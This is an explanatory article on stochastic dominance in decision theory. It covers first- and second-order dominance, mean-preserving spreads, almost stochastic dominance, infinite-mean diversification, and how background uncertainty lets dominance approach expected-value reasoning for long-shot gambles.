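# Stochastic dominance: ranking risky options without a full utility function

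## First-order dominance: odds at least as good at every level

Stochastic dominance is a method of ranking risky options by comparing their whole probability distributions. Economists, statisticians and philosophers use it to find cases in which one option is better for everyone in a broad class of decision-makers, even though they disagree about how much risk is worth taking. The simplest version is first-order dominance, in which one option gives at least as good a chance as another of reaching each level of outcome, and a better chance of reaching at least one.

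A prospect is a risky option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities, such as a lottery ticket or a donation that might save lives. The most familiar way to rank prospects is by expected value, the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability. A one-in-two chance of saving three lives has an expected value of 1.5 lives, so it ranks above saving one life for sure. Many people would still choose to save one life for sure. Expected utility theory, the orthodox account of rational choice under risk, permits this because it ranks prospects by the probability-weighted average of a utility function, a numerical scale of outcomes that need not rise in proportion to lives or money.

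The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives a standard example. A physician, Jill, can treat a patient's skin complaint with drug A, which will mostly clear it up, or with one of two other drugs. One of those two is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If a perfect cure has a utility of 100, a partial cure 90 and death −100, drug A has an expected utility of 90 and each of the others has 0. Jill should prescribe drug A, although she knows that one of the other drugs would be better.

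The ranking of risky options depends on the utility function, and expected utility theory does very little to fix that function. Its axioms guarantee that some utility function fits a consistent chooser, but for someone who cares about total welfare, it could be any increasing function of welfare. Tarsney (2019) points out in *Exceeding Expectations* that a person who cares only about saving lives can obey every axiom and still prefer a 51 per cent chance of saving 10 people to a 50 per cent chance of saving 1,000. HET Website's *Riskiness* opens with a more practical problem for economists, which is that they cannot observe utility. These problems motivate comparisons that hold for many utility functions at once.

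Such comparisons start from the cumulative distribution function, F. For each level t, F(t) is the probability that a prospect yields t or less. Low values are good news, since F(t) = 0.3 means a 70 per cent chance of getting more than t. Prospect A first-order dominates prospect B when

F_A(t) ≤ F_B(t) for every t, and F_A(t) < F_B(t) for some t.

On a graph, A's cumulative distribution curve never rises above B's and runs below it somewhere. Princeton's lecture notes *Stochastic Dominance* (2007) give two prospects over wealth between 0 and 1, with F_A(t) = 4t³ − 3t⁴ and F_B(t) = 6t² − 8t³ + 3t⁴. At t = 0.5 these are about 0.31 and 0.69, so A has a 69 per cent chance of paying more than half a unit and B only 31 per cent. A also has better odds at every other level strictly between 0 and 1.

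State-by-state dominance is more demanding than first-order dominance, though the two are easy to confuse. It requires one option to do at least as well as the other however the world turns out, and better in at least one case. Tarsney illustrates the difference with two tickets on one toss of a fair coin.

| Ticket | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Chance of at least $1 | Chance of at least $2 |
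|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads ticket | $1 | $0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Tails ticket | $0 | $2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Tails ticket first-order dominates the Heads ticket because it has the same chance of winning at least a dollar and also a chance of winning two dollars, which the Heads ticket lacks. It does not dominate state by state, because its holder is a dollar worse off if the coin lands heads.

### Agreement among all who prefer more to less

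The central theorem is that A has odds at least as good as B's at every level if and only if every non-decreasing utility function gives A at least as high an expected utility as B. Both directions have short proofs.

If everyone weakly prefers A to B, then A gives at least as good a chance as B of exceeding any given amount of money. In *Comparing Risky Prospects*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Wolitzky considers a consumer who cares only about getting more than some amount t. Her utility is 0 up to t and 1 above it, so her expected utility is her chance of getting more than t, which is 1 − F(t). Since she weakly prefers A, F_A(t) ≤ F_B(t). The same argument applies to a consumer with any other threshold, so the inequality holds for every t.

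For the other direction, build an arbitrary utility function out of such steps. Let the possible outcomes be x₀ < x₁ < … < xₙ. Anyone who reaches xᵢ has climbed every step up to it, so the expected utility of A is

u(x₀) + Σ [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)] × P(A ≥ xᵢ), summing over i from 1 to n.

If u is non-decreasing, no step goes down, and A is at least as likely as B to reach each one, so A's expected utility cannot be lower. In the coin example, with u(0) = 0, the Heads ticket has expected utility ½u(1) and the Tails ticket has ½u(1) + ½[u(2) − u(1)]. The Tails ticket has the higher expected utility if the holder values the second dollar even slightly.

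MIT OpenCourseWare's *Stochastic Dominance* reaches the same result in another way, which matters for the philosophical argument later. Assuming continuous, strictly increasing distribution functions, we draw an amount x from prospect B but pay out F_A⁻¹(F_B(x)), the amount at the same rank in A's distribution. The payout is never less than x, and the payouts have exactly A's distribution. Holding A is therefore equivalent to holding B with the winnings sometimes increased and never reduced.

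An option can have a higher expected value without dominating. Take again the even chance of saving three lives against one life for sure. The gamble has the higher expected value, but the sure option has better odds of saving at least one person (1 against ½) and worse odds of saving at least two (0 against ½). The two distribution functions cross, and neither option dominates. First-order dominance is thus a partial order, meaning that it leaves some pairs unranked, and Wolitzky remarks that these are most pairs. This is partly unavoidable, because whenever A fails to dominate B, someone who prefers more to less prefers B. Ranking more pairs means requiring agreement among a smaller group, such as only people averse to risk, as Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz did in 1970.

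The mathematics is older than its use in economics. Fishburn (1989), in *Stochastic Dominance in Nonlinear Utility Theory*, traces it to Karamata in 1932 and to Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya in 1934, and dates its entry into decision theory to the early 1950s. Quirk and Saposnik's *Admissibility and Measurable Utility Functions* (1962) brought it to readers of an economics journal, but it became a central topic only with a group of papers published between about 1969 and 1971. These included Hadar and Russell's *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects* (1969) and Hanoch and Levy's work of the same year. In *Stochastic dominance and diversification* (1971), Hadar and Russell described the theorems linking dominance to preference as the foundation for applying the method to behaviour under uncertainty. By 1982, Bawa's bibliography, *Stochastic Dominance*, listed about 400 items.

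### Why reject a dominated option?

The theorem gives anyone who maximizes expected utility and always prefers more to less a reason never to choose a dominated prospect. Philosophers usually want a reason that does not presuppose expected utility theory, and one such argument needs only two premises. Russell states them in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance* as follows:

- **Dominance:** if A is certain to turn out at least as well as B, then A is at least as good as B.
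- **Stochasticism:** two prospects with the same probability distribution over outcomes are equally good.

Russell illustrates this with a card game in which Lottie wins a scooter under gamble A if she draws a red card, under gamble B if she draws a diamond, and under gamble B′ if she draws a club. A cannot do worse than B, since every diamond is red, but it does worse than B′ if she draws a club. B and B′ each give her a one-in-four chance of the scooter, so by Stochasticism they are equally good, and A is therefore at least as good as B′ too. The same reasoning covers any pair of monetary prospects that first-order dominance ranks, because the topping-up construction always produces a prospect with the same odds as A that never pays less than B. To conclude that A is strictly better, one adds the premise that an option is strictly better than another if it is certain to do at least as well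 and not certain to tie.

Dominance needs little defence. If A is sure to turn out as well as B, then every point in B's favour is at least as strong a point in favour of A. A doubter would question Stochasticism instead, asking why it should not matter *which* card wins. Tarsney answers that a description of an outcome should already include everything the chooser cares about. Suppose someone would rather win nothing with a Heads ticket than win nothing with a Tails ticket. Then those are two different outcomes with different values, and once they are listed separately the Tails ticket no longer dominates. This is a good answer, but it means that dominance has force only after the outcomes have been described in full, and a more detailed description produces fewer dominated options.

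Meacham, in *Difference Minimizing Theory*, likens both Stochasticism and the ban on dominated options to a "Moorean fact", something more certain than any argument against it. The main objection he answers concerns gambles without a finite expected utility. Seidenfeld and colleagues proved in 2009 that, for such gambles, Stochasticism and some other plausible-looking assumptions together lead to a contradiction. Meacham holds that their argument fails and builds a theory for these gambles that keeps both principles.

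Rivals of expected utility theory also obey the rule. Tarsney knows of no widely discussed normative theory that breaks it, and names Quiggin's rank-dependent theory and Buchak's risk-weighted theory among those that comply. These theories let a person give extra weight to the worst or best cases by replacing each probability P(A ≥ xᵢ) in the sum of steps with r(P(A ≥ xᵢ)), where r is an increasing function. Because r is increasing, better odds at every step still cannot produce a lower total.

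Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's model of how people actually choose, originally reweighted the probability of each separate outcome, giving small probabilities disproportionately large weights. Suppose a 20 per cent chance gets a weight of 0.26, a 10 per cent chance gets 0.19, and value is proportional to dollars. A 20 per cent chance of $100 then scores 26. Splitting it into a 10 per cent chance of $100 and a 10 per cent chance of $99 makes the gamble plainly worse but raises its score to nearly 38. Largely because of violations like this, Tversky and Kahneman's cumulative version of 1992, which satisfies dominance, replaced the original. Prospect theory is descriptive, so its revision is only indirect evidence about what is rational, but it does suggest that economists found the violations odd.

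### Outcomes that cannot be compared

Stochasticism faces a more serious problem when some outcomes are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. A sign of incomparability is that adding a small bonus to one outcome does not settle the choice. Someone torn between a holiday in the mountains and one by the sea may be just as torn after being offered a dollar to choose the mountains.

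Suppose a fair coin decides which of two sealed boxes holds the mountain voucher and which holds the sea voucher, and a dollar is taped to the left box. Philosophers call this opaque sweetening. The left box offers the same odds of each holiday as the right box, plus a dollar, so by the two premises it is better. But however the coin fell, the left box holds one holiday and comes with a dollar, the right box holds the other holiday, and the chooser has no preference between the two. Since she would have no preference after learning how the coin fell, it is unclear why she must have one now.

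Russell cites Schoenfield's *Decision Making in the Face of Parity* (2014) and Bales, Cohen and Handfield's *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* as opposing Stochasticism in such cases. Bader's *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) defends stochastic dominance. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* also defends it, and rejects the rule that one need not disfavour a gamble, such as the right box, if one is sure not to prefer the outcome the alternative would have brought.

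The intuition behind the opposition can survive in a weaker form. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) proposes that one lottery can be better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. The left box meets this condition, because mountains plus a dollar is better than mountains. Lederman proves that a theory can satisfy both this principle and stochastic dominance, but it must give up the Independence axiom of expected utility theory, by which mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, never changes their ranking. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use a closely related principle to argue against incomparability itself. If some values are incomparable, that principle conflicts with the idea that an option is better if it gives some people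 better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. If their argument succeeds, the boxes no longer pose a puzzle.

Russell found a separate problem in the definition. Suppose Inga wants to write in a café with good coffee and a calm room. Having both is best, having neither is by far the worst, and having only good coffee is incomparable to having only a calm room.

| Outcome | Percolator | Quixote's |
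|---|---|---|
| Coffee and calm | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Coffee only | 0 | 1/3 |
| Calm only | 0 | 1/3 |
| Neither | 1/3 | 0 |

The Percolator has the better chance of providing both coffee and calm. The two cafés tie, at 2/3, on the chance of something at least as good as coffee only, and again on the chance of something at least as good as calm only. Both are certain to provide something at least as good as having neither. The Percolator therefore dominates by the usual definition. But if an afternoon with neither is bad enough, and having both is only a little better than having one, Quixote's is clearly the better choice. The two premises don't support the Percolator either, because however the states are rearranged, it yields the worst outcome a third of the time and Quixote's never does.

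The mistake is to use only single outcomes as thresholds. "At least coffee or at least calm" is a threshold too, and Quixote's is certain to meet it, while the Percolator has only a 2/3 chance. Russell therefore considers testing every set of outcomes that contains, along with any member, everything at least as good. This handles Inga's case and all others with finitely many outcomes, but it fails in some cases with infinitely many. Suppose Lexy cares infinitely more about love than money, and the amount of love she will get is random, spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever she does. Each of these sets has the same probability whether or not she picks up a $100 bill from the pavement, so by this test leaving it there is at least as good as taking it.

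Russell's final definition returns to matching. A dominates B if one can assign probabilities to pairs of outcomes, one from each prospect, so that each prospect keeps its own distribution and all the probability falls on pairs in which A's outcome is at least as good as B's. For money, or anything else measurable in real numbers, this agrees with the ordinary definition. In Inga's case no such matching exists in either direction, so the definition leaves the cafés unranked. For the two boxes, a matching exists that pairs mountains plus a dollar with mountains, and sea plus a dollar with sea. The left box therefore dominates even under this definition, and anyone who thinks it permissible to take the right one has to give up Stochasticism.

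## Second-order dominance, and what neither order can rank

First-order dominance requires the agreement of everyone who prefers more to less, including people who enjoy gambling. Most people are more cautious and would rather have $50 than an even chance of $0 or $100. Expected utility theory represents this caution, called risk aversion, with a concave utility function, in which each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. Prospect A second-order dominates prospect B when every risk-averse person who prefers more to less finds A at least as good as B, and some find it better.

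The test uses the areas under the two cumulative distribution functions. A second-order dominates B when

∫ F_A(x) dx ≤ ∫ F_B(x) dx for every t, with a strict inequality for some t,

where both integrals run from the bottom of the scale up to t. For a sure $50, F is 0 below 50 and 1 from there on. For the gamble, F is ½ between 0 and 100 and 1 from there on.

| t | Area up to t, sure $50 | Area up to t, even chance of $0 or $100 |
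|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 0 | 25 |
| 75 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 |

Above $100 the areas stay equal, so the sure $50 second-order dominates the gamble. First-order dominance does not rank this pair, because only the gamble offers a chance of more than $50.

The area up to t is the average amount by which a prospect falls short of t. The gamble falls $75 short of a $75 target half the time, for an average shortfall of $37.50, while the sure $50 always falls $25 short. An equivalent test is to cap every prize at t and compare the averages. The capped average is the expected utility of someone with the utility function min(x, t), who values every dollar equally up to t and places no value on more.

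These capped functions replace the steps used in the proof for first-order dominance. For example, a function with slope 3 up to 10, slope 1 from 10 to 20 and slope 0 after that is 2·min(x, 10) + min(x, 20). With finitely many outcomes, every non-decreasing concave function is a sum of this kind plus a constant. So if A's average is at least as high as B's under every cap, A's expected utility is at least as high as B's for everyone in the group.

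For one prospect to dominate another under this test, its worst outcome must be at least as good and its average at least as high, since a cap above every outcome leaves the averages unchanged. Saving one life for sure and an even chance of saving three remain unranked, because the gamble saves more lives on average but might save none.

Some people avoid risk at one level of wealth and seek it at another. To cover such preferences, Müller and colleagues defined a range of intermediate orders, which Wang, Zou and Xie (2026) summarize in *Dynamic stochastic multi-attribute group decision-making based on fractional-order stochastic dominance criteria*. These orders allow utility to steepen as outcomes improve, but only up to a fixed factor. For example, if the sure $50 is raised to $60, everyone whose utility steepens by a factor of at most 1.5 finds it at least as good as the gamble.

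### Three meanings of "riskier"

When two prospects have the same average, second-order dominance becomes a pure comparison of risk. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) set out in *Increasing Risk* to say what makes one prospect riskier than another, and showed that three natural answers coincide:

- Every risk-averse person finds A at least as good as B.
- B has the same distribution as A plus noise, where the noise averages zero whatever A's outcome.
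- B results from A by mean-preserving spreads, each of which moves probability outwards from the middle of the distribution and leaves the average unchanged.

The even chance of $0 or $100 is a sure $50 plus noise that adds or subtracts $50 on a coin toss. The noise has to average zero at each outcome of A, not just overall. A side payment that added $10 after a bad outcome and took away $10 after an equally likely good one would average zero overall, but it would act as insurance. When the condition holds, risk-averse people dislike the noise because it replaces every outcome x with a gamble that averages x.

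A series of spreads can be much harder to spot. Abe (2024) discusses an example in *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk*, given here with the prizes multiplied by ten. Each of two lotteries has ten equally likely tickets, seven of which pay $10. The other three pay $3, $5 and $8 in lottery A, and $1, $6 and $9 in lottery B. B is riskier, though this isn't obvious because two of its three low prizes are better than A's. One spread moves $3 and $5 out to $1 and $7, and another moves $7 and $8 out to $6 and $9. Every risk-averse person therefore finds A at least as good as B.

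The original proof had a gap. Rothschild and Stiglitz defined a spread as moving probability from two separate middle points to two points further out. Rasmusen (2019) recounts in *The Story of "Defining the Mean-Preserving Spread"* that he found a mistake while teaching the paper around 1990, and that Rothschild conceded "a glitch in our proof". Rasmusen and Emmanuel Petrakis proposed taking probability from a single middle point, and claimed that the two definitions were equivalent. Abe reports that Deb and Seo disproved that claim in 2011 but showed that the theorem holds under the single-point definition. The original kind of spread cannot be applied to a sure $50, because all of its probability lies at one point. MIT OpenCourseWare avoids the problem by defining a mean-preserving spread as added noise.

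### Why lower variance is not enough

The traditional measure of risk is variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If A second-order dominates B and they have the same mean, A's variance cannot be higher than B's. But a lower variance does not guarantee dominance, as two rescue programmes show.

| Programme | Lives saved | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 with probability 0.1, 10 with probability 0.9 | 9 | 9 |
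| B | 7 with probability 0.9, 27 with probability 0.1 | 9 | 36 |

B has four times the variance of A, but nine-tenths of B's variance comes from the chance of saving 27 people, which nobody would consider a drawback. Risk-averse people can disagree about these programmes. Someone with utility min(x, 10) prefers A, which scores 9 against B's 7.3. Someone with utility min(x, 7), who cares above all about not saving too few, prefers B, which scores 7 against A's 6.3. B also scores higher under a common utility function, √x, with 2.90 against A's 2.85, despite its higher variance.

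Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that variance reliably ranks prospects with equal averages only for someone whose utility function is quadratic. Such a function is strange because a concave quadratic eventually turns downwards, and beyond that point saving more people would count as worse. Variance is safer when the prospects' distributions differ only in position and scale.

When the averages differ, penalizing variance can even lead someone to choose a first-order dominated option. One of the earlier coin tickets pays $1 on heads, and the other pays $2 on tails. The Heads ticket has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, and the Tails ticket has a mean and variance of 1. Someone who scores prospects by mean minus variance gives the Heads ticket 0.25 and the Tails ticket 0, and so chooses the dominated Heads ticket.

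### Trivial flaws and almost stochastic dominance

Dominance avoids such mistakes, but a slightly lower worst outcome can prevent it. Almost everyone would choose a gamble that pays $9.99 with probability 0.01 and $1,000,000 with probability 0.99 over a sure $10. But the gamble does not dominate in either sense, however large the prize, because its worst outcome is a cent lower. A person with utility min(x, 10), who counts as risk-averse, would prefer the sure $10.

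Leshno and Levy (2002) proposed a remedy, almost stochastic dominance, in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*. For the first-order version, take the area between the two distribution functions where the favoured prospect has the worse odds, and divide it by the total area between them. The favoured prospect almost dominates if this ratio is no more than a chosen limit ε, which must be below one half. In this example, the first area is 0.01 high and 0.01 wide, or 0.0001, and the total area is about 990,000, so the ratio is about one in 10 billion.

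That fraction also determines who must agree with the ranking. The gamble appeals least to someone who values extra money as highly as possible between $9.99 and $10 and as little as possible above $10. Even this person prefers the gamble unless a dollar in the first range is worth more than about 9.9 billion times as much to them as a dollar in the second. In general, an ε-almost dominating prospect is at least as good for everyone whose highest marginal utility is at most 1/ε − 1 times their lowest. As ε approaches one half, the rule covers only people with straight-line utility functions and becomes a comparison of averages.

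Someone has to choose ε, however, and the theory does not supply a value. Leshno and Levy acknowledge that the choice is subjective and suggest experiments to find the point at which, say, 95 per cent of subjects choose the favoured prospect. Such experiments would measure how common a preference is, but would not show that the remaining 5 per cent are unreasonable. Some of the excluded preferences are also standard in economics. On a range that starts at zero, any limit on marginal utility excludes the logarithmic function, because its slope is infinite there.

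The case for holding more shares over longer horizons depends on which preferences are excluded. Financial advisers often recommend more shares to people who will invest for longer, and Leshno and Levy give an example in which the violation falls below one part in a million after 50 periods. Paul Samuelson had objected that an investor with constant relative risk aversion, whose attitude to a given percentage gain or loss is the same at every level of wealth, has no reason to change her mix of investments as the horizon grows. Leshno and Levy accept the mathematics but classify such investors as extreme. Constant relative risk aversion is one of the most widely used assumptions in finance, so the disagreement is now about whose preferences should count.

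However small a fixed ε is, a one-in-a-million chance of a large enough prize almost dominates a sure $10, because the area in the gamble's favour grows without limit as the prize grows. Defenders of the rule may not want this result. The rule leaves out anyone whose utility levels off, and these are the people who would refuse the gamble.

The 2002 definition of almost second-order dominance needed correction, though the first-order definition stands. Tzeng, Huang and Shih (2013) gave a counterexample in *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance*. One prospect pays 2 with probability ¾ and 5 with probability ¼, and the other pays 1 with probability ¼ and 3 with probability ¾. The first almost dominates the second under the 2002 definition with ε = 1/5, but a utility function that the definition permits ranks the second higher. Their revised definition measures violations in the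 accumulated areas that second-order dominance uses, instead of in the distribution functions themselves.

### Prospects with infinite averages

So far, averages have ranked more pairs of options than dominance does, but dominance ranks more when the averages are infinite. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins 2^m dollars if this happens on toss m. The prize is $2 with probability ½, $4 with probability ¼, $8 with probability ⅛, and so on. Each possible prize adds $1 to the average, so the average is infinite.

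Adding $1 to every prize makes the game plainly better, but both versions have an infinite average, so expected value cannot rank one above the other. First-order dominance ranks the new game higher, even if that game is played with a different coin.

The usual case for diversification also requires a finite mean. Suppose someone can hold either one draw from a distribution or the average of two independent draws. If the distribution has a finite mean, the single draw is the average plus noise, so every risk-averse person finds the average at least as good. But the average cannot first-order dominate the single draw unless there is no risk, because first-order dominance would require a higher mean and the two means are equal.

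In the St. Petersburg game, however, the average of two draws does first-order dominate a single draw. For example, the average has a ¾ chance of exceeding $2, since it does so unless both draws pay $2, while a single draw has a ½ chance.

| Level | One draw | Average of two draws |
|---|---|---|
| More than $2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| At least $4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| More than $4 | 1/4 | 7/16 |
| At least $8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
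| More than $8 | 1/8 | 15/64 |

The pattern continues. The average and a single draw are equally likely to reach each power of two, and the average is more likely to reach amounts just above it. Vincent (2026) notes in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* that doubling the number of draws always produces an average that dominates the original one, but that the average of three draws does not dominate a single draw. The average of three reaches $8 with probability 61/256, slightly less than the single draw's ¼.

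For losses, the same result is bad news. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) proved in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* that, for independent losses from the same infinite-mean Pareto distribution, any weighted average is more likely than a single loss to exceed every threshold above the minimum. In a Pareto distribution, the chance of exceeding x falls as a power of x. For example, a loss might reach x million dollars with probability 1/x, for every x of at least 1. Since each loss is at least 1, the average of two reaches x whenever either of them reaches 2x − 1. For x = 2, the probability that at least one reaches 3 is 1 − (⅔)² = 5/9, already more than the single loss's ½. The same calculation gives more than 1/x at every x above 1. Sharing makes each person's part of a loss smaller but exposes everyone to more losses, and with tails this heavy the extra exposure matters more.

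Anyone who prefers smaller losses would seem to have a reason not to share, whatever their attitude to risk. But Chen and colleagues point out that a risk-averse person's expected utility is minus infinity under both arrangements, so it does not rank them. Second-order dominance does not help, because the average shortfall below any target is also infinite. The result does apply to Value-at-Risk, a measure used in bank and insurance regulation, which is the loss a portfolio will not exceed with a given probability. The diversified portfolio has the higher Value-at-Risk at every probability.

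For profits, the advice reverses. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* that spreading a fixed investment more evenly across independent, infinite-mean Pareto profits raises the probability of exceeding any given level above the minimum, so equal shares are best even for people who like risk.

In 2025 Müller and, separately, Arab and colleagues extended the result on single and diversified losses to wider families of distributions. *Further Developments on Stochastic Dominance for Convex Combinations of Infinite-Mean Random Variables* (Zeng, Zou and colleagues, 2025) maps how several such families overlap. One sufficient condition, due to Vincent, is that x times the probability of a loss exceeding x never falls as x rises. The result fails for the average of three St. Petersburg draws, so an infinite mean alone is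 not enough.

Researchers have fitted infinite-mean models to losses from nuclear accidents, cyberattacks and earthquakes, but real losses have an upper limit, and any limit makes the mean finite. The diversified loss then cannot be worse at every threshold. Suppose that no loss in the example above can exceed $1 billion. The average of two losses reaches $1 billion only if both do, which is far less likely than a single loss reaching it. But the earlier calculation still holds for every threshold x up to about $500 million, because it needs only one loss to reach 2x − 1. An insurer that would fail at a loss of $100 million is therefore still safer with one whole loss than with half of each of two.

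## How uncertainty about the rest of the world creates dominance

The comparisons so far have treated each prospect as the only uncertain thing in the chooser's life. But an investor who picks a fund may also own a house and might lose her job, and someone who wants the world to go well does not know how well the rest of it is going. Background uncertainty is uncertainty about value that the present choice does not affect and that is independent of how the choice turns out. Although it adds the same unknown amount to every option, it can make one option first-order dominate another when neither dominates without it. Tarsney noticed this effect, as Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz did independently in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2019), and he knows of no earlier mention of it.

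Tarsney begins with a choice between doing nothing and taking a Basic Gamble, which has even odds of saving two lives or causing one death. Neither option dominates the other, because the gamble could turn out better or worse than doing nothing.

Now suppose that the value of everything else in the world, measured in lives, is equally likely to be any whole number from −50 to 50, where a negative total means that the bad outweighs the good. A successful gamble raises the overall total from below 0 to at least 0 if it starts at −2 or −1. A failed gamble lowers the total from at least 0 to below 0 only if it starts at 0. Since success and failure are equally likely, gambling raises the chance of a total of at least 0 by 1/202. The same reasoning works at almost every other level, but it fails at −50, because doing nothing guarantees a total of at least −50, while the gamble might end at −51.

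For dominance, then, the background must have no bottom edge. More exactly, the gamble dominates if, for every level x,

P(x − 2 ≤ background < x) > P(x ≤ background < x + 1).

The first interval contains the totals that a success raises to x or above, and the second contains those that a failure lowers to below x. The first is twice as wide. So if the background's probability density never varies by more than a factor of 2 within a span of 3 lives, the density in the first interval is at least half that in the second, and the first interval holds at least as much probability. The condition is easy to meet in the upper tail, because the density falls as x rises. It is harder to meet in the lower tail, where the density is higher in the second interval.

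A normal distribution fails there, however wide it is, because its density falls ever more steeply towards the extremes. With a standard deviation of 100 lives, the gamble improves the odds of reaching every level down to about −4,800 and worsens them below that. The chance of a total that low is less than 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰, but first-order dominance requires that the odds be no worse at any level. The background must have large tails, meaning that its density falls no faster than exponentially. The Laplace distribution only just qualifies, because its density falls exponentially on either side of a sharp peak. Its scale, b, is the number of lives over which the density falls by a factor of e (about 2.7), and the Basic Gamble dominates once b exceeds about 2.1.

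Thin tails are not enough to create dominance, because very cautious people still refuse the gamble. Someone with the utility function −e^(−λx) refuses the Basic Gamble if λ, her degree of caution, is above about 0.48. An independent background multiplies the expected utility of both options by the same number. If that number is finite, she still refuses, so the gamble cannot dominate. The number is always finite with a normal background, but with a Laplace background it is infinite once b reaches 1/λ. Her expected utility is then minus infinity whether or not she gambles, so it cannot rank the options, as with the infinite-mean losses in the previous section.

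### From means and variances to dominance

Pomatto and colleagues proved two general theorems:

- If X and Y have finite means and X has the higher one, there is an independent background Z such that X + Z first-order dominates Y + Z.
- If X and Y have the same mean and finite variances, and X has the lower variance, there is an independent Z such that X + Z second-order dominates Y + Z.

The first theorem works because the difference between two means equals the net area between the distribution functions. Adding a background replaces the gap between the functions at each level with a weighted average of the gaps around it. If the weights are nearly equal, this average has the same sign as the net area. Keeping them nearly equal at even the most extreme levels is hard, because no probability distribution can be flat over an infinite range. Pomatto and colleagues do it by using normal noise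 plus a random number of further noise terms (usually zero).

Adding more independent noise never undoes dominance, so for any finite list of gambles with different means and tails that are not too heavy, a single source of background uncertainty can make each gamble dominate all those with lower expected values. Anyone who respects first-order dominance must then choose among them as if indifferent to risk.

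The second theorem partly restores variance as a guide to ranking risky options. Risk-averse people could disagree about the two rescue programmes in the previous section, even though A had the lower variance. Background uncertainty that follows a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10 lives is enough to make A second-order dominate B.

The noise has to be large compared with the stakes, but not absurdly so. For an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10, Pomatto and colleagues construct a sufficient background with a standard deviation of $3,525, using a mixture that gives 99 per cent of the weight to a normal distribution and the rest to a heavier-tailed one. For an even chance of winning $100 or losing $50, a standard deviation of $4,551 is enough. They compare these amounts to the risks people already bear from unemployment and house prices. But the theorems show only that a suitable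 background exists, and the distribution of a household's actual risks may have the wrong shape. If bankruptcy sets a minimum on its wealth, for example, dominance can fail at that minimum, as it did at −50.

### How close dominance comes to expected value

Tarsney's sufficient condition applies to any background and any two options with finitely many outcomes. It uses the same areas between distribution functions as almost stochastic dominance. The favoured option dominates if the area where it has the better odds, divided by the area where it has the worse odds, is greater than the largest factor by which the background density changes over a span as wide as the range of outcomes. For the Basic Gamble, the areas are 1 and ½ and the range is 3, which gives the factor of 2 found earlier. Stretching a large-tailed background brings this largest factor down towards 1, so the ranking by dominance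 approaches the ranking by expected value.

To see how close it comes, Tarsney takes a Laplace background with a scale of about 167, which puts 95 per cent of its probability within 500 lives of zero. He also tries a Cauchy background with the same 95 per cent range but much heavier tails. He considers a gamble that causes one death with probability ½, saves some number of lives with probability p, and otherwise does nothing.

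| Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | p at which expected value favours it | p at which it dominates, Laplace | p at which it dominates, Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.2523 | 0.2597 |
| 2,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0030 | 0.0095 |

For the small prize, dominance requires almost exactly the same probability as expected value does. For the large prize, it requires a probability 12 times as high as expected value does with the Laplace background, and 38 times as high with the Cauchy.

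Raising the prize further would hardly help. For a level x far down in the lower tail, the gamble can lift the total to x only if it succeeds and the background is below x, so it adds at most p × P(background < x) to the chance of reaching x. It subtracts ½ × P(x ≤ background < x + 1). In the lower tail of a Laplace distribution, the probability between x and x + 1 is about 1/b times the probability below x. Even if success would save infinitely many lives, the gamble therefore cannot dominate unless p is at least about 1/(2b), or 0.003 when b is 167.

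His necessary condition extends the point to other cases. For the favoured option to dominate, the most it improves the odds of reaching any given level, taken alone, must exceed the most its possible disadvantages reduce such odds once the background is included. With a long shot, the improvement can never exceed the probability of winning. If we keep multiplying the prize and dividing its probability by the same number, dominance therefore eventually disappears, even though the expected value stays the same.

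### One life for sure, or a tiny chance of 10⁵²

This limit matters to people who want to do as much good as possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that the future could hold the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. A project with a one in 10³⁰ chance of preventing an existential catastrophe would then save an expected 10²² lives, far more than saving one person for sure.

By the same calculation as before, however, a long shot dominates saving one life only if its probability is above roughly 1/b. For backgrounds of other shapes, Tarsney's rule of thumb puts the threshold at one divided by the width of the range that holds the middle half of the probability. He thinks it safe to assume that this range is at least 10⁹ lives wide for the total value in the universe, which puts the threshold at about 10⁻⁹ or lower. If it is near 10⁻⁹, a project with a one-in-a-million chance of success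 is compulsory for someone who cares about total value, and one with a chance of 10⁻³⁰ is optional. Increasing the prize from 10⁵² lives to infinitely many hardly changes the threshold, but if the alternative is saving 100 people for sure instead of one, the threshold is about a hundred times higher.

However, 10⁹ is a lower bound on the uncertainty, and justifying a decision to decline a long shot requires an upper bound. The observable universe contains up to a few trillion galaxies. Someone who has no idea whether a typical galaxy holds ten billion people is uncertain by around 10²² lives, which lowers the threshold to about 10⁻²². If the uncertainty were much wider than 10³⁰ lives, even the 10⁻³⁰ project would be required. Tarsney concedes that dominance may require some gambles that seem fanatical, but he argues that the case for rejecting dominated options is far stronger than our intuitions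 about such gambles, so we would have discovered a good reason to take them.

### Is avoiding dominated options enough?

Tarsney proposes that an option is rationally permissible under uncertainty exactly when no available alternative first-order dominates it. He calls this view "radically revisionary" and knows of only one earlier advocate, Charles Manski in 2011. *Noûs* has since accepted another of Tarsney's papers, *Expected Value, to a Point*, on moral choice under background uncertainty.

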